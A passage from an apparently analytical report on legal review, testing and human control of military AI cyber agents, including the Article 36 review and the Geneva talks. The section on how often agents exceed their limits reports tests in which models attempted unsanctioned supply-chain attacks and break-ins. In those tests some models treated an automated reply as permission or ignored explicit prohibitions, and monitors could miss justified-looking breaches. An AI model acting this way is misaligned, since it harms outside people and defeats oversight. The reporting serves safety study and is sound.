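The closest American equivalent is a framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024 with its national security memorandum on AI. The framework banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, it required agencies to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and keep people in charge of it, although an agency's chief AI officer could waive some requirements. It relied more on lists of uses than on grades, and had no tiered approvals like Britain's.

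The framework's legal standing is now doubtful. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and ordered a review of actions taken under that order. The revocation did not by itself cancel the memorandum, so an American programme would need to confirm the outcome of the review before relying on the framework. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued new rules requiring impact assessments and testing before high-impact AI is used, but the rules exclude national security systems.

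Directive 3000.09 excludes military cyber systems, so they fall under the Pentagon's more general rules. Unlike JSP 936, none of the public rules links a grade of cyber risk to a particular approver, though classified orders may.

### Whether standards should rise with autonomy

Many people think design standards should be stricter for more autonomous systems. Each decision handed from a person to the software removes a chance to catch a mistake, so the software has to be right more often. The objection is that standards should follow expected harm, because otherwise engineers would spend more effort on a harmless autonomous tool than on the disk-erasing script.

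A simple formula shows how the two views fit together:

expected harm = number of actions × chance of a mistake × chance that nobody corrects it × harm per uncorrected mistake

Autonomy mainly affects the first and third terms. Suppose the agent proposes one strike a day on a server like the clinic's, 2 percent of its proposals are mistaken, and a mistaken strike loses 300 appointments. Without review, the expected loss is six appointments a day. An officer who catches three in four mistakes reduces it to 1.5. If the agent could only suspend the server for a few minutes, so that a mistake lost ten appointments, the expected loss would be 0.2 a day without review. With these invented numbers, limiting the damage from each mistake reduces the expected loss more than adding an officer does.

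Expected harm is the better principle, but it is hard to apply to a new agent because nobody knows how likely the agent is to make a mistake. Because it is an average, it also hides rare disasters such as NotPetya. Autonomy is much easier to observe, since an assessor can determine it from the design before the system has a track record. It therefore makes sense to use high autonomy as the trigger for closer scrutiny and expected harm as the basis for how strict the final requirements are. JSP 936 is close to this position. It requires performance evidence in proportion to the risk of failure, and separately tells assessors to consider the human decisions that autonomy removes.

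### How often agents exceed their limits

The best public evidence on the chance of a mistake comes from civilian tests, and that chance varies greatly with the conditions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs (8 percent). In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

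The rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

AISI's setup contributed to the result. Errors in some prompts led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. The instructions listed the networks in scope and, according to OpenAI, named several systems as out of scope, but they did not explain what the agents could do with the internet connection. Still, some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

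AISI then built simulated tests to study the behaviour safely. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that put models in difficult cyber challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The researchers generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times, again with the classifiers off. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29 percent of samples. The rate was 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios.

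Clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to act against out-of-scope targets. In the ten scenarios that had most often triggered this behavior in early testing, it did so in 26 of 50 samples. When the researchers added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. This is encouraging for a military user because the line is easy to add, but 8 percent is still far too high for a system that could damage a clinic's server.

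Asking a human for permission is not a safeguard if a script answers instead. In the same ten scenarios, Astra sent the operator a request to approve a specific action in 82 percent of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as permission.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. The company reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both sets of results could be accurate, since the situations differed. An approver therefore cannot treat a breach rate from one test as a fixed property of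 the model.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its past evaluation runs that might have had internet access and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. This apparently much lower rate is not directly comparable with AISI's 10 runs in 122, because a break-in is a narrower category than an unsanctioned action and most of the reviewed runs may have given the agent little reason to leave its limits.

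Asking an agent about its limits is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the July incident with simulated responses and added evidence that the software maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They asked models about the situation and separately let them continue the task. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to its summary of earlier work.

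### What the civilian tests show about military systems

Tests with safeguards switched off are more relevant to armed forces than to users of a product that has them on, because a force that wants an agent to attack cannot leave on a filter that blocks attacks. A purely defensive agent could keep more of the filters. The tests also show that a capable model can go beyond its instructions without anyone telling it to, so instructions alone are not a sufficient safeguard.

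The AISI tests do not show how often a military agent would do this. Military developers may train the model differently, give it narrower permissions or watch it more closely. The example agent has only three kinds of action, so if its permissions hold, it cannot open accounts or write to strangers, whatever its model outputs. Breaches would more likely involve isolating the wrong machines or blocking the wrong traffic, which the tests did not measure. The tests also provide no evidence about programs with fixed rules.

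The rates could be too high, since AISI chose hard tasks and some models may have attacked because they thought the people involved were simulated. They could also be too low, since some runs ended before the agent could finish an attack and some newer models seem to behave better when they suspect that someone is testing them. In wartime, an adversary would also try to mislead the agent.

Testing whether an agent can break into a network does not show whether it will stay within its permitted area. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, though Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested whether agents respect boundaries, using 30 tasks that an agent could complete only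 by leaving its permitted area. Models with very similar capability differed significantly in how well they stayed inside. *ScopeBench* also found 331 additional violations in runs where the agent never submitted an answer, so a military tester who examined only successful runs would miss many breaches.

AISI's July prompts contained errors, and in the December test a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. If a specialist institute cannot fully control a network it built, a military team should be cautious about claiming to know the operating conditions in someone else's network.

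### How small risks accumulate

A low chance of a breach per action can still produce a high chance over a whole operation. Suppose the example agent stays within its limits with probability 0.999 on each action, and that the actions are independent. At ten actions a minute, it takes 500 actions in 50 minutes. The chance of at least one breach is then:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The chance of at least one breach is about 39 percent in less than an hour. Over a day of 14,400 actions, the defenders should expect about 14 breaches, and a day without any would be extremely unlikely. To keep the daily chance of any breach below 1 percent, they would need a breach rate of about seven in ten million actions.

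Testing cannot easily establish a rate that low. For 95 percent confidence, the agent would have to complete about 4.3 million test actions without a breach, which would take roughly 300 days at its normal pace. The defenders could instead run 300 copies for one day, but this would work only if the copies met different situations. Limiting what a breach can do, for example with the cap on isolated machines, is more practical.

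Assuming that breaches are independent can overstate the chance of one occurring. In AISI's July runs, the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. If the example agent's breaches came in bursts of ten at the same average rate, a burst would start once in 10,000 actions, and the chance of any breach in 50 minutes would fall to about 5 percent. But the defenders would face ten breaches at once, which could be worse than ten separate ones if each isolated another machine that the same supply convoy needed.

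The assumption can also make the risk look too low, because 0.999 is an average over the test conditions, and conditions during an attack may be harder. If the agent's reliability drops to 0.99 for 100 of the 500 actions while an intruder feeds it misleading traffic, the chance of at least one breach rises from 39 to about 75 percent.

The same problem affects the controls that reduce a system's residual risk, because a checker may miss the errors that the agent tends to make. Ghanem's ratio ρ measures this effect. Suppose the defenders add an AI monitor that misses 5 percent of planted breaches. If its mistakes are independent of the agent's, the chance of an undetected breach in 50 minutes is about 2.5 percent. If the monitor accepts the agent's reasoning and misses half of its actual breaches, the chance is 22 percent. This could well happen, since Järviniemi and colleagues report that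 Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A risk assessment based on the planted breaches would give the lower figure, and the decision to approve the agent could then go to someone too junior.

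## Legal review and testing before use

Whoever approves the agent also needs to know whether it would be a lawful weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state may not field it if every use would be unlawful, and if only some uses would be, the reviewer has to identify them and attach limits.

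The reviewer assesses the weapon's normal or expected use against all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law as well as IHL, and need not foresee every misuse. Article 36 does not specify who conducts the review. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, accepts that a committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser could do it. But he doubts that a commander in the field would have the technical help, or the breadth of legal knowledge, to review a complex AI system.

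### Which states must review their weapons

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites, fewer than 20 states were known to conduct reviews. This weakens the argument that the duty has become customary law, which would bind every state. The two non-parties known to conduct reviews do not support that argument either. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects custom, while Israel praises legal reviews without accepting a duty to carry them out.

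A better argument starts from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states "to respect and to ensure respect for" their rules. A state can hardly do this if it fields weapons without knowing whether they can be used within those rules. The ICRC and Buchan both conclude that non-parties must review their weapons too, but Buchan thinks this duty applies only before fielding and covers only IHL. Such a review could clear the example agent's strike without considering the sovereignty of the state where the server is located.

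### When software counts as a weapon

No treaty defines "weapon", "means of warfare" or "method of warfare", the three terms in Article 36, so each state uses its own definitions. A weapon is usually an instrument for carrying out attacks. Means of warfare also include equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, and a method is the way a force uses weapons or other means. Some states, including France, Germany and Japan, count the loss of a computer's function as harm, so more software is subject to review under their definitions.

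The lawyers Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt argue that code is only ever a method of warfare, because the target computer does the damage by following instructions. Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, two Australian specialists in weapons reviews, write in the collection edited by Liivoja and Väljataga that, on this view, a party to the Protocol would still have to review methods, but states usually do this for a whole category of operations rather than for each tool. A non-party would probably have no legal duty to review code at all. In practice, the United States and the United Kingdom do review cyber capabilities.

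Tools for spying, reconnaissance and gaining access usually aren't reviewed unless they are integral to an attack. As a result, code that wipes a target's operating system would normally need review, but code that a tool uses to erase itself would not, even though the two may be very similar. Tattersall and Copeland describe an alternative, borrowed from aviation and car safety, in which reviewers examine any component that could cause serious harm. This approach seems wiser for software that spreads, such as NotPetya.

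A tool that only recommends targets may still need legal review. Buchan would require a review of Gospel, an Israeli system that suggests buildings and other structures for attack, even though officers make the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a similar tool might fall outside its process. A force must still comply with the law when it uses software that is exempt from review, but nobody has to check beforehand that the software can be used lawfully.

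### The nine steps

A conventional review examines the instrument and presumes that soldiers will use it lawfully. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption fails when software carries out some of the soldiers' decisions, so the reviewer must examine those decisions as well. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for AI used in targeting. Tattersall and Copeland's review has nine steps, given here with the evidence that a reviewer would need from engineers:

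1. Describe the design and performance. Engineers identify the parts that gain access, spread the tool and do the damage, and explain how a person can override them. They also describe the target's systems, because the effect depends on both.
2. Define the normal or expected use. The reviewer needs the intended effect, the types of target and the setting. A tool built for one operation may never report back, so evidence of its performance has to come from tests.
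3. Decide whether it is a new weapon, means or method, and which parts need review. Engineers trace which code helps to find, choose or damage a target.
4. Look for specific prohibitions. No treaty bans autonomous cyber capabilities as such, but a state might read the rules on booby traps as covering some of them. Engineers supply the trigger and say what the target computer controls.
5. Apply the general law of armed conflict, including the bans on indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering and, where the software carries out such decisions, proportionality and precautions. Engineers supply error rates for each decision and evidence of how far the effects could spread.
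6. Apply other international law, such as neutrality and human rights. Engineers map the countries the code will pass through and say what it will leave behind on other people's machines.
7. Consider the public interest and the Martens clause, which preserves the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no treaty rule applies. States disagree on whether a weapon can be unlawful under the clause alone. Engineers mainly need to explain which decisions people still make.
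8. Check whether domestic law lets the armed forces hold and use the tool. Engineers say where it will run and what data it will collect.
9. Clear the tool, clear it with conditions, or refuse. The decision should also say what would require a new review, and engineers should record the exact version they tested.

Applying the general law is the hardest step because it does not define "feasible" and "excessive" numerically. Tattersall and Copeland suggest that developers set a measurable performance standard, such as 99 percent certainty that an object is a military objective. The reviewer then checks that this standard is at least as strict as what the law requires of a human decision-maker. In 2021, they knew of no algorithm that could weigh proportionality as fully as a person. A state can partly avoid the problem by allowing the tool to attack only where little or no civilian harm is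 expected.

Testers also need enough cases to show that a system meets the standard. To show with 95 percent confidence that the example agent picks the right server at least 99 percent of the time, they would need it to handle 299 varied cases without a mistake. An agent that got 2 percent wrong, the rate assumed in the earlier calculations, would have about one chance in 400 of passing. If it failed, its engineers would have to improve it, or the reviewer could limit its approval to making proposals for an officer to check.

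### Testing on a copy of the network

Tattersall and Copeland adapt a five-stage testing loop from earlier work by Copeland and Luke Reynoldson. Testers first examine the code and any training data. They then run the tool against an isolated copy of the target device. Next they move to a cyber range, a simulated network where they can change the conditions and see whether the effects spread. For important targets they may add a scale model of the physical equipment, as Stuxnet's makers probably did. Finally, they test the tool in a live environment, usually without the part that does the damage.

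If a tool fails a test, it goes back to an earlier stage or the reviewer narrows its permitted use. The order of testing is sensible because the cheapest and safest tests come first. But each copy of a target is only as accurate as the intelligence used to build it, and because a cyber range has no real customers, testers may not discover who depends on a server.

### What to check after clearance

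In a 2019 blog post published by the ICRC, the Harvard legal researcher Dustin Lewis lists sixteen elements that reviewers of AI weapons might consider. He does not claim that the law requires them, and several overlap with the nine steps. The most useful additions concern systems already in service.

Reconstructability means that investigators can establish the inputs, the software's functions and outputs, and who adopted each component, well enough for a court to examine what happened. For the example agent, this would mean keeping the traffic it analysed, the model version, the analyst's findings and the officer's approval, rather than only a log entry reading "server disabled".

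Lewis also wants reviewers to assess whether operators can monitor the system continuously and set thresholds that deactivate it or trigger another review. Operators should stop using the system if a critical safety feature has degraded. For instance, if the agent's log fails, the agent should lose the power to disable servers until someone repairs the log.

Another of his elements is "normative inversion", in which software treats everyone as a lawful target until something shows otherwise. The law presumes the opposite in cases of doubt. A cyber agent would make this error if it treated every server sending hostile traffic as military. Testers could check for this by giving the agent incomplete information and seeing whether it still proposes a strike.

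### When a change needs a new review

Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole service life. Buchan thinks the law requires a state to repeat the review only after a material change to the system or to the state's legal obligations. Modifying defensive software to pursue an enemy into the enemy's own networks would be a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. His reading fits the word "new" in Article 36 better. But with a learned model, the engineers may not know whether a change is material until they have tested it, so the state needs continuous testing even if it does not need continuous legal review.

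Tattersall and Copeland leave open whether a change to the code or to its predictable effects should matter more. Effects are the better guide, since a large rewrite may change nothing legally relevant, while a small adjustment may alter which servers the agent selects. Tattersall and Copeland expect the extra testing to make reviews longer and more expensive but give no figures, so the costs below are invented.

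An update to a model should trigger a new review if it adds a new action or type of target, or if performance drops on the tests that supported the original clearance. If the developer updates the model weekly and each version is tested on 299 new cases, preparing them at 20 minutes each would take about 100 hours a week, enough to occupy three analysts. Reusing the old cases takes much less time, but developers may tune the model to them.

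The defenders could instead rerun the old cases and add 30 new ones, which would take ten hours. If an update raised the error rate to 10 percent, they would find at least one mistake in the new cases about 96 percent of the time. If it raised the rate to only 2 percent, they would find none more often than not. The defenders could also keep the reviewed version for three months, but it might fail to recognise newer attacks.

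A system that learns in use is harder to review because it has no separate versions. The safest option is to freeze the working copy, train another copy offline, and test that copy before release, though the system then adapts more slowly. A compromise is to let the agent adjust a few settings, such as its sensitivity to unusual traffic, within a range that testers have already covered. The system should be reviewed again if it leaves that range or if its answers to a fixed set of test cases drift. In the example, the defenders could let the agent learn when to isolate machines but freeze the part that proposes strikes.

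A general-purpose commercial model may not become part of a weapon until a force connects it to the right tools. Any new tool or permission that allows a new effect on a target should therefore trigger a legal review, even if the model itself has not changed. The buyer must conduct its own review because, as Buchan stresses, a state cannot rely on the legal opinion of the vendor or another state. The vendor's tests may also be poor evidence, especially if the vendor ran them with safety filters on.

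The vendor may also refuse to show its code, in which case Tattersall and Copeland suggest testing the effects to a higher level of statistical confidence or asking the developer for assurances. More testing can be expensive. Raising the standard from 99 to 99.9 percent, for example, increases the number of error-free cases required from 299 to 2,995. Assurances cost less, but the state has to trust a company that wants to make the sale. A contract should at least require notice before the vendor changes the model, or let the force run a fixed copy on its own computers.

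Testers cannot copy some target networks because nobody outside knows how they work. More intelligence would help, but collecting it takes time and may expose the operation, and entering the network to look around may be unlawful. Testers can test the components separately, or build limits into the tool so that it activates only on an exact configuration, though it may then do nothing if the adversary has installed a routine update. If new intelligence shows that the target differs from the test copy, the tool should be reviewed again. If the reviewer cannot predict how the tool would spread, the tool should not be allowed to spread by itself.

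### Reviewing the example agent

Isolating one of the force's own machines needs no Article 36 review because it is not an act against the adversary. Blocking traffic at the boundary normally needs none either. Disabling the server abroad does need review, at least for states that treat a computer's loss of function as harm, and a cautious state would review it even if it did not take that view. The review must include the traffic analysis that selects the server, even though the agent uses the same analysis for isolation and blocking. If the defenders first fielded an agent that could only isolate and block, adding the power to disable servers would be the material change.

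The reviewer might describe the normal or expected use as follows: during an armed conflict, and after an officer's approval, the agent disables a server that enemy forces are using to attack the logistics network. Since hosting companies commonly put several customers on one machine, the description should include servers that civilians share. Treating a clinic's presence on such a server as a rare accident would leave the most important case out of the tests.

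The reviewer could clear the agent on these conditions:

- an analyst confirms the server's military use, and checks who else uses it, within the hour before the strike;
- the agent suspends the server for a set period rather than erasing anything;
- each approval covers one server and expires after 30 minutes;
- the agent cannot copy itself to the server or reach other machines through it;
- the agent loses its power to disable servers if its log or its stop control fails;
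- any new tool, wider permission or failed regression test suspends the clearance.

Clearance covers the capability but does not settle whether each strike is lawful. A legal adviser would still have to consider whether the defender may act against a particular server in a third state at a particular time. If the defenders wanted to use the capability outside an armed conflict, they would need separate advice, because the review assumed that IHL applied.

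### What a weak review looks like

Suppose testers give the agent's model 1,000 descriptions of servers and ask which ones the defenders may disable. It answers 990 correctly, and the reviewer approves the agent because its model scored 99 percent. But only 20 of the descriptions involved servers with civilian users, and all ten mistakes were among them. Results broken down by type of server would have shown the reviewer that the model was wrong in half of the cases that mattered most.

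The larger omission is that nobody tested the permissions. The model could only give answers in the test, but in service the force connects it to a stolen administrator account at the hosting company, which controls 400 servers. The reviewers assumed that a mistake would affect one machine, but a single wrong command could shut down all 400. Another round of questions would not reveal the problem, because the model is the same one that passed. Testers would have to use an account with the same permissions on a copy of the company's control system and try to make the agent disable a server that the officer had not approved.

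## How much human control the law requires

A legal review can clear the example agent for use without settling whether a person must take part in each strike. The main treaties on armed conflict do not mention human control over weapons, so governments and lawyers infer any such requirement from general rules about attacks, and they reach different answers. In September 2026, after three years of talks in Geneva, states agreed on a text about the question, but they read it in conflicting ways.

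### What governments and lawyers claim

Jensen, an American law professor, argues that the law does not require human judgment in choosing and attacking targets. He says the rules on precautions require an analysis, which a machine may carry out if it can do so as well as a person. He also cites weapons already in service, such as Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours and attack radars that match its settings. The Harpy shows that at least one state uses weapons that pick targets without live control. But it searches only for military radars, which takes much less analysis than deciding whether to disable a server that a clinic also uses.

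The US government reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Its law of war manual places the legal duties on people and does not require weapons to make legal judgments. Its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks describes the aim as making machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A commander must therefore judge the attack, but may do so before launch and need not be able to steer the weapon afterwards. The paper adds that an operator who approves every strike by reflex has control but exercises little judgment.

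The ICRC reads the same rules as requiring people to make judgments about the circumstances of each attack. At the last session of the Geneva talks, which began on 31 August 2026, the ICRC agreed with several states that the law does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon system, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Humans must instead control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them.

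Some legal scholars take a middle position and treat precautions as a duty of due diligence, which means making every reasonable effort to prevent harm. How much live control this requires depends on the system, how a force deploys it and how quickly its surroundings change. These scholars would allow an attack without live control only in narrow cases, such as when a commander has already verified the target and the setting is unlikely to change.

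The United Kingdom sees control as spread over a system's whole life. It told the same session that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a force needs, but that human judgment about the expected effects is essential. On this view, a cap on the agent's actions is a form of control, provided someone chose the cap with those effects in mind.

### Where the positions divide

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". "Those" most naturally means people. Jensen's position is strongest if the phrase identifies who must ensure the analysis is done, rather than who does it.

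Even if the duty falls on a person, it is unclear how much that person may decide at once. Suppose an officer switches the example agent on for a month, and it disables one foreign server a day. If the whole month is one attack, a single judgment at the start might cover it. If each server is a separate attack, the law requires thirty judgments, and the officer has not considered any of the servers individually. The ICRC's phrase "a specific attack" favours the second reading, but it does not establish where one attack ends and the next begins.

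A related dispute is over how old the forecast behind a proportionality judgment may be. The rule compares expected harm with anticipated advantage, so every judgment under it is partly a forecast. Singapore made this point in Geneva when it argued that the law does not demand perfect prediction.

Suppose an officer approves a list of servers that enemy forces are using, and each day 2 percent of them return to purely civilian use. After 30 days, about 45 percent of the list is out of date (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45). If the officer checks a server in the hour before the strike, the chance that it has returned to civilian use since the check is less than 0.1 percent. The military advantage of a strike can also expire. For example, disabling a server to protect a supply convoy achieves little once the convoy has arrived.

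The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. An object that is military only because of its current use, like a civilian bus carrying soldiers, may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. An approved list of radars would therefore stay valid much longer than a list of rented servers. The proposal would also rule out many of the targets that cyber forces most want to reach, because attackers often work through ordinary commercial machines.

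Accountability is another reason to involve a person. Panama told the session that human control is necessary to establish who is legally responsible for a violation. This argument applies mainly to individuals, because a state answers for what its armed forces do with a weapon however far away the operator was. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who switched the agent on three weeks earlier may not have known that it would disable a clinic's server. Putting someone close to the act does not solve the problem by itself, because an officer with 30 seconds to object would be easy to blame but would have had little influence. The argument supports having an identifiable person make an informed decision, which could happen some time before the strike.

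### Two strikes without live control

These disagreements matter more for some operations than for others. In one hypothetical operation, a force has spent months preparing a program for the control computer of a single air-defence radar. The computer is on a closed military network, and the program activates only on that computer's exact configuration and cannot copy itself elsewhere.

The situation is different when the example agent replies automatically, after someone has switched off the requirement for an officer's approval. The agent traces hostile traffic to the server abroad and disables that server within seconds. Nobody had planned for the server or knew about the clinic.

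None of the parties to the dispute has stated a view on these cases, so the answers below are inferences from their general positions. The answers assume that both operations count as attacks and leave aside the rights of the state where the server is located.

| | Planned strike on the radar computer | Automatic reply against the server |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen | Lawful if the program hits the right target and the expected civilian harm is not excessive | Lawful only if the agent can perform the legal analysis itself |
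| US government | Lawful if the commander made the necessary judgments before launch | Lawful only if the commander could judge this kind of reply beforehand |
| ICRC | Probably lawful, because people can foresee and limit the effects | Probably unlawful, because nobody assessed the effects on this server's users |
| Due-diligence scholars | One of the narrow cases that need no live control | Needs live control |
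| United Kingdom | Earlier testing and limits can provide enough control | Earlier limits would have to allow for shared servers |

All five positions would probably allow the strike on the radar computer. The automatic reply would be hard to justify under any of them, though for different reasons. Jensen's position is the most permissive in principle, but it helps the defenders only if their agent can weigh a clinic's lost appointments against a military advantage, and there is little evidence that current software can do this reliably. The choice of legal theory may therefore matter less for now than what the defenders knew before they switched the agent on.

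Singapore used air defence as its example when it objected to constant human control. Threats arrive within seconds, so a person could not intervene meaningfully while the system operates. This is a good argument for letting the example agent block traffic by itself, since a block stops the incoming threat much as an interceptor stops a missile. It is a weaker argument for disabling the server, because the physical equivalent would be an automatic strike on the launch site, which could be in a town.

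### How "meaningful human control" lost its adjective

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. In 2023 they asked the group to draft the elements of an instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

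Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to rule out arrangements in which a person only presses a button when told to. Many states liked the phrase, but they never agreed on a test for it. American policy already used a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

By November 2024 the experts' draft referred to "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2025 draft placed the word "judgement" before "control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked whether this phrase would let people exercise control indirectly, for example before the system selects a target. Requiring control to suit the context makes it easier to apply the same rule to a missile interceptor and a slow-moving drone. It also makes a breach harder to prove,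 because the force that uses the weapon usually knows the context best.

In the final week the order changed again, to "control and human judgment". OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a South Korean participant, reports that the United States led the push for this change, with support from Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Egypt objected that a state might claim to comply by adding a safety device to the machine. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China also wanted to keep human judgment first. Israel said that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, could suggest continuous supervision, and that people can also exercise judgment by designing a system, limiting how it operates and deciding whether to activate it.

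In return, Ireland and Norway obtained a sentence stating that, regardless of how control works, "human beings need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary" for compliance with IHL, and must implement those measures in practice. This largely answers Egypt's concern. For the example agent, a factory-set limit on the number of strikes would not be enough if nobody had considered whether it suited the operation. The officers would need to choose the limit and make sure the agent was running with it.

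### What states agreed in September 2026

The group formally adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair summarised the result to a preparatory meeting later that month, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes lethal autonomous weapon systems, affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them, and requires control and human judgment. It also covers responsibility and measures to reduce risk, including a requirement that people can understand a system's use and anticipated effects.

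Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions in the last days of bargaining. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of systems. These cuts matter for a learned model, since an officer can hardly foresee the effects of an agent that behaves unpredictably. The remaining requirement to understand the anticipated effects may cover some of what was cut, but it gives an engineer less to test.

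Human Rights Watch also objects that the text now refers only to IHL instead of all international law. The chair described the standard as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is somewhat wider than IHL. The difference could affect the strike on the server abroad, because the chair's phrase more clearly includes the law of neutrality.

States also disagreed about whether the control measures are mandatory. The draft before them in the final week included limits on a system's targets, duration, area and scale of operation. The ICRC called these a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, though the details vary. Canada did not think that existing law requires these measures or that they must all be applied together. Bangladesh worried that wording such as "can limit" would make the safeguards optional.

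Some of these limits are hard to apply to software. A geographic boundary does little to restrict an agent that can reach servers on three continents through one account, so the nearest equivalent would be a list of permitted addresses. The ICRC and several states also wanted to restore a reference to the number of engagements, which would be easier to apply. For example, an order could allow the agent to disable one server per approval.

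The text is not binding. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington sought flexibility on human judgment. An automatic United Nations transcript records Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stating before the text was adopted that its references to control and human judgment create no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. Russia considers human control important but wants each state to choose its form. A commander can use the elements as a checklist, but they are less useful as evidence of what the law already requires, because several states accepted them on the understanding that they add nothing to it.

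### Whether the text covers software that injures no one

A program that disables a server may never hurt anybody, so it is uncertain whether a text about "lethal" weapons would cover it. In 2025 the draft defined "lethal" as having the capacity to cause death, but still counted systems used only to damage objects (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The chair's team removed the definition in January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

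On the last day the chair put on record that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its purpose or primary function. A program that could open the gates of a dam would therefore still be covered on a day when it only deleted files. It is less clear whether the description covers software that could never injure anyone. The word "lethal" suggests that it does not, but the chair's explanation emphasises the ability to identify, select and engage a target.

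The word "weapon" is probably a larger obstacle. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of "one or more weapons and technological components". States disagree on whether code alone can be a weapon, a disagreement that also arises in legal reviews. The process also seems to have focused on physical weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among the subjects of the convention's existing protocols. The meeting page of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes a field manual on autonomous weapons whose scenarios cover air, land and sea but not cyberspace.

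The text therefore probably does not cover a tool that can only interrupt data or services, though a state that counts a computer's loss of function as harm could argue otherwise. The text much more plausibly covers software that can cause deaths by manipulating physical equipment, especially if the software chooses its own targets.

The example agent might also fall outside the description because an officer chooses the server. The description excludes systems that engage only targets selected by people, including a "specific group of targets". Pakistan feared that a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, could count as a specific group, which would exclude a system that chose its own targets. Pakistan, the ICRC, Brazil and others wanted the phrase "group of specific targets" instead.

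They lost, but the chair removed much of the difficulty by explaining that personnel must have determined the group themselves. A category within which the system picks its targets does not qualify. Three servers that an officer has identified would be a specific group, whereas "any server sending hostile traffic" would be a category. This explanation is in the meeting record, so a lawyer who consulted only the report could miss it.

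Because of the emphasis on capability, a reviewer could reasonably treat the agent as an autonomous weapon for this purpose if it can disable servers without approval and only a changeable setting stops it from doing so. The defenders would have a better case that it is not one if the agent had no working credentials for a server until an officer issued them.

### Two more years without a treaty mandate

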